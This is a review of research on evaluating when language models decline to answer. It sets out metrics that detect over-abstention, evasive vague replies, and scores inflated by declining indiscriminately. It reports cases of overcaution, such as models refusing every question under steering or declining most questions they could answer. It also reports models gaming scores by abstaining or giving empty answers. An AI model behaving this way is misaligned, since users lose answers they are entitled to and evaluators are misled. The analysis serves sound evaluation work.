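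Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) later questioned what the advantage means. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they argue that any model will be better at predicting models that resemble it, and that it resembles itself most. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from different random starting values.

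This is a serious objection to calling the effect introspection, but it matters less for abstention. A near-twin probably knows many of the same facts, so even a signal that works equally well for both can separate what they know from what other models know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, without concluding that they are aware of their own processing.

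Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict their own and each other's responses to changed prompts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple probe on the numerical form of the input matched the model's reports about itself, which again suggests that the answers were available from the question.

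### Generic answers about oneself

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked whether models' descriptions of themselves are about the models at all. They measured 12 models on nine tests of behaviour, including giving in to users, exploiting flaws in a task, and lying under pressure. One test, called Capability, measured how well models did in different subjects. They had each model predict its own rates, then changed whom the question was about. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

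| Source of the prediction | All nine tests | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, with the questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

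Removing the model from the question made no detectable difference. Other models' descriptions of themselves matched the model better than its own description did. Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a small improvement.

Naming the model changed the overall level of its answers. Models predicted higher capability for themselves than for AI agents in general, and rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower. That bias would make a model decline too few questions.

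The Capability result is the least informative about self-knowledge, because only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model. Models find the same subjects hard, so at that level there was almost nothing to know about one model that didn't also apply to the others. Models could still differ on individual questions, as Ashuach and colleagues found for facts. On some of the other tests, nearly all the variation was specific to the model, and the models still failed to predict it.

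### When a judgement of difficulty is enough

A user who wants fewer false answers may reasonably not care why a model abstains. In the example with models A and B, judging difficulty raises the net score from 0 to +40, as much as self-knowledge does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also acknowledges that lower confidence on hard-looking questions may improve reliability without reflecting self-knowledge.

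An outside judge can even work better than the model's own confidence. Xiao and colleagues withheld Llama3-70B's least trustworthy answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong. Using their small general predictor to choose which answers to withhold gave 30.0% more coverage than using Llama's own confidence. The predictor could read the answers, so it was checking them as well as judging the questions.

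The difference matters when a model has learned things that others haven't. For example, a company might train a model on its internal documents. If the model judged questions by how obscure they looked, it would decline one about an old invoice even though it had learned the answer. It might also confidently answer an easy-looking question about something missing from its training data.

The distinction also matters when someone else takes over the declined questions. Suppose users of model A pass all 500 of them to model B. If A declines based on how hard the questions are in general, B gets only 50 right, because most of the questions it receives are hard for both models. If A declines based on its own knowledge, B gets 130 right, and the two models together answer 580 of the 1,000 questions correctly. Under the difficulty rule they answer 500 correctly, which is no more than either model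 would get right by answering everything alone.

Cues in the question can also stop working when the questions change. On ParaRel, the question-only classifier lost 25 of its 33 points above chance on new topics. A developer who trained a model to decline based on such cues would see a higher abstention score on familiar topics but might lose most of the gain on others. Matching questions by topic removes one cue, but the matched questions can still differ in how obscure they look. To rule out that cue, a tester also needs other models' answers to the same questions and can then score the contested questions separately.

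## Paired answerable controls

Paired controls match each question that a model should decline with one that it should answer, as similar as possible in topic, wording and length. The model earns credit for a pair only if it declines the unanswerable question and answers the other correctly. The pair score is the share of pairs that earn credit.

A model that declines every question scores 0, because it never answers the answerable question in a pair. A model that answers every question also scores 0. So does a model that answers every question in one topic and declines every question in another, because both questions in a pair come from the same topic.

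### What random declining can earn

Suppose a model declines each question with probability *d*, regardless of its content. It declines the unanswerable question with probability *d* and answers its answerable partner with probability 1 − *d*, so its expected pair score is at most *d*(1 − *d*). This peaks at 25%, when *d* is one half. If 90% of the model's answers to the partners are correct, the maximum falls to 22.5%. The same model could score about 47% on the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct abstention.

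Varying the decline rate by topic doesn't raise the 25% limit, because the expected score is then the average of *d*(1 − *d*) over the topics, and that is at most 25% for each topic. The limit assumes that the model sees one question at a time. If it saw both questions in a pair, it could decline one at random, answer the other, and score up to 50%, so a tester should ask them in separate conversations.

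The pair score contains information that separate rates for the two halves of a test don't. These three models would have the same rates on 100 pairs:

| Behaviour | Unanswerable questions declined | Partners answered correctly | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines both questions in 50 pairs, answers both in 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Declines half of all questions at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
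| Correct in 50 pairs, exactly backwards in 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows a weakness in the pair score. That model declines answerable questions as often as unanswerable ones, yet it scores twice the limit for random declining. A tester can catch this by also counting backwards pairs, in which the model declines the answerable question and answers the unanswerable one. Subtracting these from the pairs it gets right gives 0 for this model and an average of 0 for random declining.

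If a paper publishes only the two rates, *a* and *b*, the pair score must still lie between *a* + *b* − 100% (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two rates. These limits are sometimes enough to show an improvement. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests a monitor that prompts a model to abstain when the model's activations suggest that a maths problem has no solution. On the harder of two problem sets, R1-Distill-Llama-8B originally declined 16.9% of the unanswerable problems and solved 62.0% of the answerable ones. With the monitor, both figures were 60.9%. If the unanswerable and answerable problems pair off one to one, the pair score rose from at most 16.9% to at least 21.8%. The same reasoning shows a rise for two of the other four models.

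### Two questions about one paragraph

SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses 800 pairs of questions from it, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. A model therefore can't use the paragraph's subject or style to tell which question to decline.

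No more than three pairs came from any one article, and long paragraphs were cut to 150 words. An answerable question was kept only if its answer remained at its original position after the cut. The position matters because the same words can appear elsewhere in a paragraph without answering the question. These safeguards control for the passage, but not for the wording or length of the questions.

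Du and Hu's pairs in maths and Python code are more closely matched. Both questions in a pair use the same kind of operation. For example, one divides by zero and the other by a different number, or one looks up the tenth item in a list that is too short and the other in a list that is long enough. Using length alone to predict which question is impossible gives an AUROC of 49.8%, which is no better than chance.

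A simple probe on the activations of 11 models could tell possible from impossible maths and code questions before the models began to respond, with a mean AUROC of 93.9%. The models often answered the impossible questions anyway. In the published counts for four of the models, 184 of 386 responses to impossible questions (48%) identified the problem with the question.

On samples of about 50 unanswerable SQuAD questions, the same four models cleanly declined 0, 1, 4 and 2, so none could have had a pair score much above 8%. The prompt gave only the passage, the question and the word "Answer", so the models may have rarely declined because they weren't told they could. Du and Hu also didn't count a definite answer followed by a caveat as an abstention.

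An earlier round of their experiments shows why the paired controls matter. They steered models along the direction that separates impossible questions from possible ones and counted refusals by keyword. The table gives the percentage-point change in refusals on the maths pairs, relative to steering in a random direction.

| Model | Steering strength | Impossible questions | Answerable partners |
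|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5 | +26 | −2 |
| Llama 8B | 20 | +86 | +81 |
| Qwen 14B | 5 | +6 | +1 |
| Qwen 14B | 30 | +100 | +100 |

At a strength of 30, Qwen refused every question, so its abstention recall was perfect but its pair score was 0. Llama improved at the low strength, but most of its apparent gain at the high strength came from refusing both answerable and unanswerable questions more often.

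### Deleting one clue from a puzzle

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) built pairs from 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to translate new phrases. The examples contain everything a solver needs, so deleting one can make a question unanswerable while leaving the rest of the puzzle unchanged.

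To choose which example to delete, they calculate a Question Damage Score for each one:

1. They list the words in the examples that also appear in each question or its official answer, and treat these as the words the question requires.
2. They find the words that occur in only one example.
3. An example's score is the number of questions that require at least one word found only in that example.

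In a puzzle about the Pali language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two questions require that word, so deleting the example makes both unanswerable. Majmudar and Filatova delete the example with the highest score. By this measure, 46 puzzles have at least one example whose deletion makes a question unanswerable. In the other seven, every question remains answerable after any single example is deleted.

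Three models were told to reply "N/A" when the examples weren't sufficient. The table shows how many puzzles each model declined. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Original declined | Damaged version declined | Only damaged version declined | Only original declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 9 |

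Claude looks the most cautious on the damaged puzzles alone, but it also declined nine complete puzzles that it attempted once a clue was removed. If it had chosen 13 originals and 15 damaged puzzles to decline at random, the last two columns would be expected to show about 11 and 9, which matches the actual counts. Its abstentions are therefore no evidence that it noticed the missing clues.

The counts are crude because they cover whole puzzles and include cases with no output. A deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so an ideal model would decline those and answer the rest.

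The label "unanswerable" can also be wrong. The score treats text between spaces as one word, but a solver might work out a missing word from parts that appear in other examples. A model may also have memorized a published puzzle from its training data. Gemini's accuracy on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after an example that Gemini had labeled essential was deleted. Declining isn't clearly the right response to a question the model can still answer.

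### Replacing a real concept with an invented one

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 invented concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", and fragments of conference names produce "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.

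Their hallucination rate is the share of these questions on which a model doesn't abstain, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Of the six models they ran on the whole benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 7.3%, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B with 9.1%. Gemma 3 12B had the highest, 73.3%.

To check whether the best models were just reluctant to answer, Jung and Gonen plotted each model's abstention rate on invented concepts against its rate on common real ones. Many models declined far more questions about invented concepts than about real ones, so they weren't declining indiscriminately. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen suggest that these models' good results may partly come from a general tendency to abstain.

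Llama's results by type of question support this. When asked directly whether a term existed, on a subset of invented terms, it failed to deny or doubt the term's existence in 14% of cases. When asked when the term originated, it failed to abstain in less than 1% of cases. An ability to recognise invented terms can't easily explain the difference, since Llama did worse when asked outright whether they existed, so it may just avoid giving dates.

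The plot isn't a pair score, because the real concepts aren't matched one-to-one with the invented ones and the grader didn't check whether answers about the real concepts were correct. Some of the real concepts are also poor controls. A question about where a scientific term originated may have no good answer. Models often accepted that a common concept was real but said that no date or place applied, and some of those abstentions were probably right.

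### UnknownBench and a more cautious model

UnknownBench's NEC subset asks about made-up concepts, RefuNQ replaces nouns in ordinary questions with made-up ones, and FalseQA asks questions with false premises. Each subset also has answerable questions.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a training method called Recall Rewrite. Ordinary supervised tuning can teach a model to state facts it doesn't know, because the example responses contain them. Recall Rewrite first removes from those responses the claims that the model can't consistently recall by itself. The table compares Qwen3-4B after ordinary tuning and after Recall Rewrite. Over-abstention here is the share of answerable questions the model declined, calculated from the published precision and recall.

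| Subset | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Abstention F1 | Estimated pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 67.4 → 68.7 | 50% → 50% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 56.4 → 68.8 | 39% → 49% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 58.0 → 69.9 | 38% → 42% |

Recall Rewrite raised F1 on all three subsets, but only to two to three points above the 66.7 that declining every question would have scored. Over-abstention roughly doubled on each subset. The last column estimates the pair score, assuming that a model's decisions on the two halves of a pair are unrelated and that every answer it attempts is correct. By that estimate, the method helped with invented concepts, helped a little with replaced nouns and made no difference on false premises.

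The true pair scores could be different because Becker and colleagues balanced the two halves by discarding questions at random, without keeping paired questions together, and because the test counts only whether the model declined.

Becker and colleagues' main measure of factual accuracy counts a refusal as fully supported by evidence, so it doesn't control for declining. On 500 requests for biographies, the score rose from 34% after ordinary tuning to 76% with Recall Rewrite, which declined 252 of them. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the increase partly reflects a more conservative model. Most of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up, but it also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

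### Removing a qualifier

A question can also become unanswerable because it is ambiguous. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* pairs "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" with a version that omits "2006" and so could refer to an earlier film. The questions in each pair share a template and differ only in the part that should make the model abstain. The same method turns a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* into one about a made-up novel called *Starlight Reverie*.

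Writing the answerable and unanswerable questions from the same template prevents other differences between them. If they come from separate datasets, a difference in style or subject can look like a difference in answerability. In the paper's experiments, steering directions calculated from template pairs changed abstention more than directions calculated from separately sourced questions.

Even so, both examples have weaknesses as tests. The year "2006" almost gives away the answer to the clear question, and the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is very widely known. A model could also respond well to the ambiguous question without declining, by giving the dates of both films.

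### The answerable half of AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) already contains much of the material for a pair score. For three sets of maths and science problems and one of medical questions, it includes both the original question and a copy without its context. A dataset on social stereotypes has versions with ambiguous context and versions with enough detail to answer. Several others, including SQuAD 2.0, mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

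The headline result, abstention recall, does not count how a model responds to these answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate precision and F1, but they focus on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision.

That was a reasonable choice for those models, which mainly answered too much, but it doesn't protect against a later model trained to abstain more. Precision can also be high even when a model over-abstains a lot. On a balanced test, a model that declines 95% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones has a precision of 83%.

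Recall can also make a change look worse than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models tuned for reasoning had 24% lower recall on average than the models they came from. The same tuning improved accuracy on the answerable maths and science problems. F1 also fell, but it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. The pair score could have risen or fallen, and someone could calculate it from the four datasets with original and stripped questions.

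### Cues that the editing leaves behind

The 25% limit applies only to a model whose decisions ignore every difference between the two questions in a pair. A model that responds to a side effect of the editing can do much better. Removing the context from a maths problem makes it much shorter, so a model that declined all short questions could get an excellent pair score. Invented words can also look strange, and people rated PhantomBench's invented entities as less specific than rare real ones.

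Testers can check for such cues in the questions by training a small classifier to distinguish the answerable half from the unanswerable half using only the text, or a single feature such as length. Du and Hu matched AbstentionBench's grade-school maths questions so that length didn't predict which half a question belonged to. Their probe still separated the two halves with an AUROC of 79.9%, so length wasn't its only cue.

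A classifier's success doesn't always mean the test is flawed, because whether information is missing is itself a feature of the text. Asking the model for its reason can help. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Qwen3-14B declined 54.2% of the unanswerable problems in the harder set and correctly explained what was wrong with 48.2%. Most of its abstentions therefore came with evidence that it had found the flaw in the problem.

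### Partners that are too easy

A model can get a high pair score while declining many questions it could answer correctly, if the answerable question in each pair is easy. PhantomBench's common concepts, for example, each appear at least 500 times in the document collection. Suppose a model declines 95% of questions about invented concepts, 5% about common ones and 85% about rare ones. If its answers about real concepts are all correct and its decisions within a pair are independent, its pair score is 90% when the answerable questions are about common concepts and 14% when they are about rare ones.

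Real models seem to treat rare concepts more like invented ones. Jung and Gonen also tested concepts that appear no more than 15 times. Across combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common ones.

This doesn't prove that the models declined too much, because they may have been unable to answer questions about the rare concepts correctly. So besides making the partners harder, the tester has to know which of them the model could have answered.

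### Choosing pairs for one model

The pairs described so far test whether a model notices a problem with the question. A test of knowledge-awareness needs pairs in which both questions are answerable but the model knows the answer to only one.

Becker and colleagues' method for selecting training data shows how to find them. For each claim, a stronger model writes five differently worded questions, and the model under study answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. A tester could adapt this as follows:

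1. Collect factual questions of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of botanists, with reliable answers.
2. Make the model answer each question about ten times, in several wordings, without the option to abstain.
3. Label a question known if nearly all the answers are right and unknown if nearly all are wrong. Discard the rest.
4. Match each unknown question with a known one on the same topic, with similar wording, length and obscurity.
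5. Ask both in separate conversations, now allowing abstention, and calculate the pair score.

Repeating the questions guards against lucky guesses. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of being right on each one would get at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time.

Most of the work is in finding the pairs. With 2,000 questions, step 2 requires 20,000 graded answers. If the model clearly can answer 600 of the questions and clearly can't answer 1,000, the tester can form at most 600 pairs. Matching for obscurity will eliminate many of those, because models tend to get the famous facts right. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can provide at most one pair for every ten questions. The tester has to repeat the work for each new model, and the resulting scores are hard to compare because each model gets different questions. Becker and colleagues likewise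 describe their procedure as better suited to diagnosis than to preparing large amounts of training data.

In a stricter version, the tester would pair unknown questions that another model gets right with known questions that the other model gets wrong. A model that judged only general difficulty would then tend to decline the wrong question in each pair, so a high score would be strong evidence of self-knowledge. But if two equally accurate models agree on 80% of 2,000 questions, about the level of agreement that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions, each model gets only 200 right that the other gets wrong. That leaves at most 200 pairs, before the tester discards inconsistent answers or matches the questions by topic.

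## What an evaluation should report

No single figure shows every way of declining too much, so an evaluation should report at least the error rate, the over-abstention rate and the attempt rate from the same run, alongside the same figures for a hypothetical model that declines everything. Testers should also break these figures down by topic.

The table shows which figures would alert a reader to each strategy. "Blind" marks a figure that looks normal or even good.

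| What the model does | Error rate | Over-abstention rate | Attempt rate | Always-abstain row | Over-abstention by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | Exposes it | Blind | Exposes it | On hard tests only | Blind |
| Declines everything | Blind | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Declines at random | Blind | Exposes it, next to the attempt rate | Hint only | On hard tests only | Exposes it, next to the attempt rate |
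| Declines whole topics | Blind | Blind if it knows little about them | Blind | Blind | Exposes it |
| Withholds answers it knows | Blind | Exposes it | Hint only | Blind | Exposes it |
| Declines whatever looks obscure | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |

Readers can spot random declining by comparing the over-abstention rate with the share of all questions the model declined. A model that declines 40% of the test is choosing no better than chance if it also declines 40% of the questions it knows, but it is choosing well if it declines only 10% of them. Readers can also use the attempt rate to compare models at matched coverage, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

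Abstention precision needs a similar reference point, because on a hard test even random abstentions mostly fall on errors. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tests a method that stops a model's reasoning when a probe predicts failure, and uses the error rate the model would have without abstaining as the reference point. The method's precision stays above that error rate at every abstention rate, for two models on two datasets.

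None of these figures shows whether a model declines every question that looks obscure. Detecting this requires other models' answers to the same questions, for example in a pair score computed from the questions on which the models disagree.

### An extra row for the Arctic test

Adding the always-abstain row takes no model runs, and it can change how readers interpret a results table. In the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, half of the multiple-choice items have no correct option. Its overall accuracy measure counts both right answers and warranted abstentions, so a model that always abstained would score 50%. ChatGPT Astra scored 54.1%, but the other seven models scored below that baseline, between 26.6% and 45.8%. On abstention F1, always abstaining would score 67%, higher than all eight models, including Astra at 61.8%.

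The row doesn't show how well Astra chose which questions to decline. When the correct answer was among the options, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it attempted (calculated from the published figures), but on only about 34% of all the questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol attempted nearly all of them and got about 58% right. Astra seems to choose well, but if it knows at least as much as Sol, it declined at least two-fifths of the questions it knew the answers to.

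Wilcox and colleagues recommend reporting three figures together: how often a model abstains when a correct option exists, how often it picks an option when none is correct, and how accurate its answers are. The first figure, the false abstention rate, covers every question with a correct option, whether or not the model knows the answer. To limit it to questions the model knows, a tester has to find out what the model would have answered had it not abstained.

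### Forcing the model to answer

An evaluation can rerun the declined questions with abstention forbidden and report how many the model gets right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told models never to abstain and to guess if unsure, and warned them that abstentions would count as incorrect. OLMo 3 7B, an open model, had declined 483 of 500 questions in one setting. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right, or about 155. Even if it knew the answers to all of the other 17, it had declined about 90% of the questions it knew.

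Lucky guesses inflate this estimate. Suppose a share *a* of the declined questions turns out right, and a guess succeeds with probability *g*. The share the model really knew is then about

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

On questions with four options, 40% right under forced answering implies that the model answered about 20% correctly without guessing, if it guesses evenly among all four options on the rest. If it can always rule out one wrong option, *g* is one in three and the estimate falls to 10%. Open-ended questions have less of this problem because a blind guess is rarely right.

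The new instruction can also change the answer. Moon compared the models' abstentions with a filter that withheld the same number of answers, chosen by the models' own judgement of whether each answer was true. On average, the models declined more correct answers than the filter did, and the excess was 6.8% of the models' abstentions. The excess was 1.3% and 14.8% under two other ways of handling answers that changed between prompts.

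Some models decline to answer even when the tester forbids it. On a separate set of 3,000 questions, OLMo 3 still abstained on 28, and 432 of its responses hit the length limit. An evaluation should report how many questions remained unresolved when abstaining was forbidden.

### Using the model from before training

A developer can instead label questions "known" or "unknown" based on the model before abstention training, as An and Xu did. This doesn't require forcing the trained model to answer, but the labels describe the earlier model rather than the one being evaluated.

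Their method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ParaRel, the dataset it trained on, from 48.8% to 59.4%. So on at least 10.6% of the questions, the old model was wrong and the new model was right. These make up at least a fifth of the questions they labelled unknown, and their table of outcomes has no cell for these correct answers. If the new model had declined these questions instead, it would have earned credit for declining questions it could now answer correctly.

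Forgetting causes the opposite error. If training makes a model forget a fact, the old label counts a justified abstention as over-abstention.

The forced-answer run is the better default because it tests the model that people will use and doesn't require the original version. The split by earlier knowledge is more useful for measuring what the model lost in abstention training. Outsiders can do both when a developer releases the intermediate versions, as the developers of the four model families in Moon's main experiment did.

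### HalluLens and false refusals

*HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, already reports a form of over-abstention. For each evaluation, a language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages. The researchers assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so they count every abstention on these questions as a false refusal. The table below gives results for six of the 13 models, which date from 2024. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

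| Model | False refusals | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 12.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest error rate of the 13 models but also the highest false refusal rate. A reader who saw only the error rates would think it was the most reliable model.

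But 83% probably overstates how much knowledge Llama 3.1 8B withheld, because a small model can't recall everything in its training data. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, declined only 7.8% of the questions and got 17.3% right. If Llama 3.1 8B would also get about 17% right when forced to answer, it declined about half of the questions it could have answered correctly. A report should state whether its over-abstention rate is a share of all answerable questions or only of those the model can answer correctly.

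### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model answers when it should and how often it declines when it should. A model that always abstains scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers also gets 50%, and one that declines at random gets 50% on average.

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test models that review research papers. Given a paper and a type of weakness, a model should describe the weakness if the paper has it and reply "None" if it doesn't. The test had 1,000 cases with a real weakness and 360 without one.

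| System | Answered when it should | Declined when it should | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.1% | 31.4% | 64.7% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 95.0% | 12.2% | 53.6% |
| ActReview, final version | 95.4% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers | 100% | 0% | 50% |

DeepReviewer's 53.6% is only 3.6 points above the 50% that a system with no judgement would score. Ordinary accuracy would be more misleading, because a system that always answered would score 74% on this mix of cases.

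Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model answers too often or abstains too often, because always answering and always abstaining get the same score. Publishing the two rates it averages, as Ma and colleagues and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* do, solves this problem. Balanced accuracy also ignores whether the answers are right. In this test, any described weakness counted as an answer, even if the description was wrong.

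### Evasive answers

A model can also avoid errors by giving a vague response instead of openly declining. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, tests long answers based on a supplied document and counts a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this sentence, but the user learns nothing from it.

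Jacovi and colleagues therefore have language models judge whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. A response that fails this eligibility check counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. A model that always gave evasive responses would score 0 if the judges identified all of them.

The check suits this benchmark because the documents contain what the users ask for. On a test with unanswerable questions, the check could disqualify a model for correctly saying that the document doesn't contain the answer. Such a test would need to treat correct abstentions separately.

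*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to questions about images. A response counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Of 15 models, GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, at 65.1%, but it came fifth on accuracy, at 41.5%, because it often left out essential facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 46.9%, although it came fifth at avoiding contradictions.

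### Raising the penalty for errors

Another kind of test includes the scoring rule in the prompt, then changes the rule. Kalai and colleagues propose this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in 2026. As Moon describes their rule, the prompt gives a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives an equivalent rule, in which an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points.

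Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 400 questions, 80% on each of another 300 and 40% on each of the last 300, and its confidence in each answer matches these chances. The table gives its expected total points under the equivalent rule.

| Threshold | Points lost per error | Questions it should answer | Total if it follows the rule | Total if it answers everything | Total if it always abstains |
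|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 700 | +540 | +480 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 700 | +380 | −40 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 400 | +200 | −1,600 | 0 |

As the threshold rises, a model that follows the rule answers the same number of questions or fewer. It also never answers a question that it declined at a lower threshold, unless the stated threshold changes its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

An attempt rate that falls as the threshold rises isn't enough, because a model could produce one by declining more questions at random. On the scale where an abstention earns the threshold *t*, a model's average lead over always abstaining is its attempt rate multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on attempted questions and *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a model beats that baseline only if more than 90% of its answers are right, and declining at random wouldn't raise that share.

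The test still can't distinguish self-knowledge from coarser judgements. A model that used only its average accuracy in each topic could follow the rule by declining all questions on one topic after another as the threshold rose.

According to Moon, the *Nature* paper tested four leading models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at the 75% and 90% thresholds they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

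### Abstaining more without following the threshold

In November 2026, Moon tested whether smaller open models follow such a rule. The main experiment used 12 model versions with three to eight billion parameters, from three training stages of four model families. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. In some runs, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives abstention rates on 500 questions.

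| Model | Rule alone, at 50% / 75% / 90% | Rule with the extra line, at 50% / 75% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 / 67 / 66 | 79 / 80 / 80 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 / 16 / 14 | 38 / 40 / 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed abstention, and without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

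With the line in place, the 12 versions already abstained so often that their rates could rise only slightly. Phi-4's rate could have risen much further, but it rose by only about three points. The flat rates could also mean that the models judged nearly every answer less than 50% likely to be right. Abstaining would then be consistent with the rule, but OLMo 3's forced answers suggest that such judgements would often be far too pessimistic.

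That explanation doesn't cover the runs without the line. In those runs, the 12 versions made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, declining at one threshold but answering at a higher one. In another experiment, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly.

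With the rule alone at 75%, all 12 versions scored 0.23 to 1.08 points per question worse than always abstaining. This was partly because they lacked knowledge, as they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when forced to answer. With the extra line, their average score was slightly above always abstaining at 50% and 75%, and slightly below it at 90%. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33 points per question better than always abstaining at 75% with the rule alone.

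Applying the threshold outside the model controlled abstention more reliably. Moon asked each model whether its forced answer was true, used questions with known results to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. As the threshold rose, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4%. But when the conversion was based on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the method scored worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

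### How a fuller report can still mislead

A developer can change these figures a lot by changing the prompt. At the same 75% threshold, average abstention in Moon's study ranged from 9% with a request to keep replies short to 91% with the abstention line. A developer could publish the error rate from a cautious prompt and the over-abstention rate from a permissive one. All the figures should therefore come from one run with a published prompt, and ideally the tester would repeat the run with other wordings. Behaviour learned in training can be just as sensitive to wording. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the threshold, it answered 1% of questions at the 75% threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%.

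An evaluation should also report how it counts abstentions, because the method can change the rate substantially. A language model that judged whole replies counted 20% of one model's responses as abstentions, while a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted only 1%.

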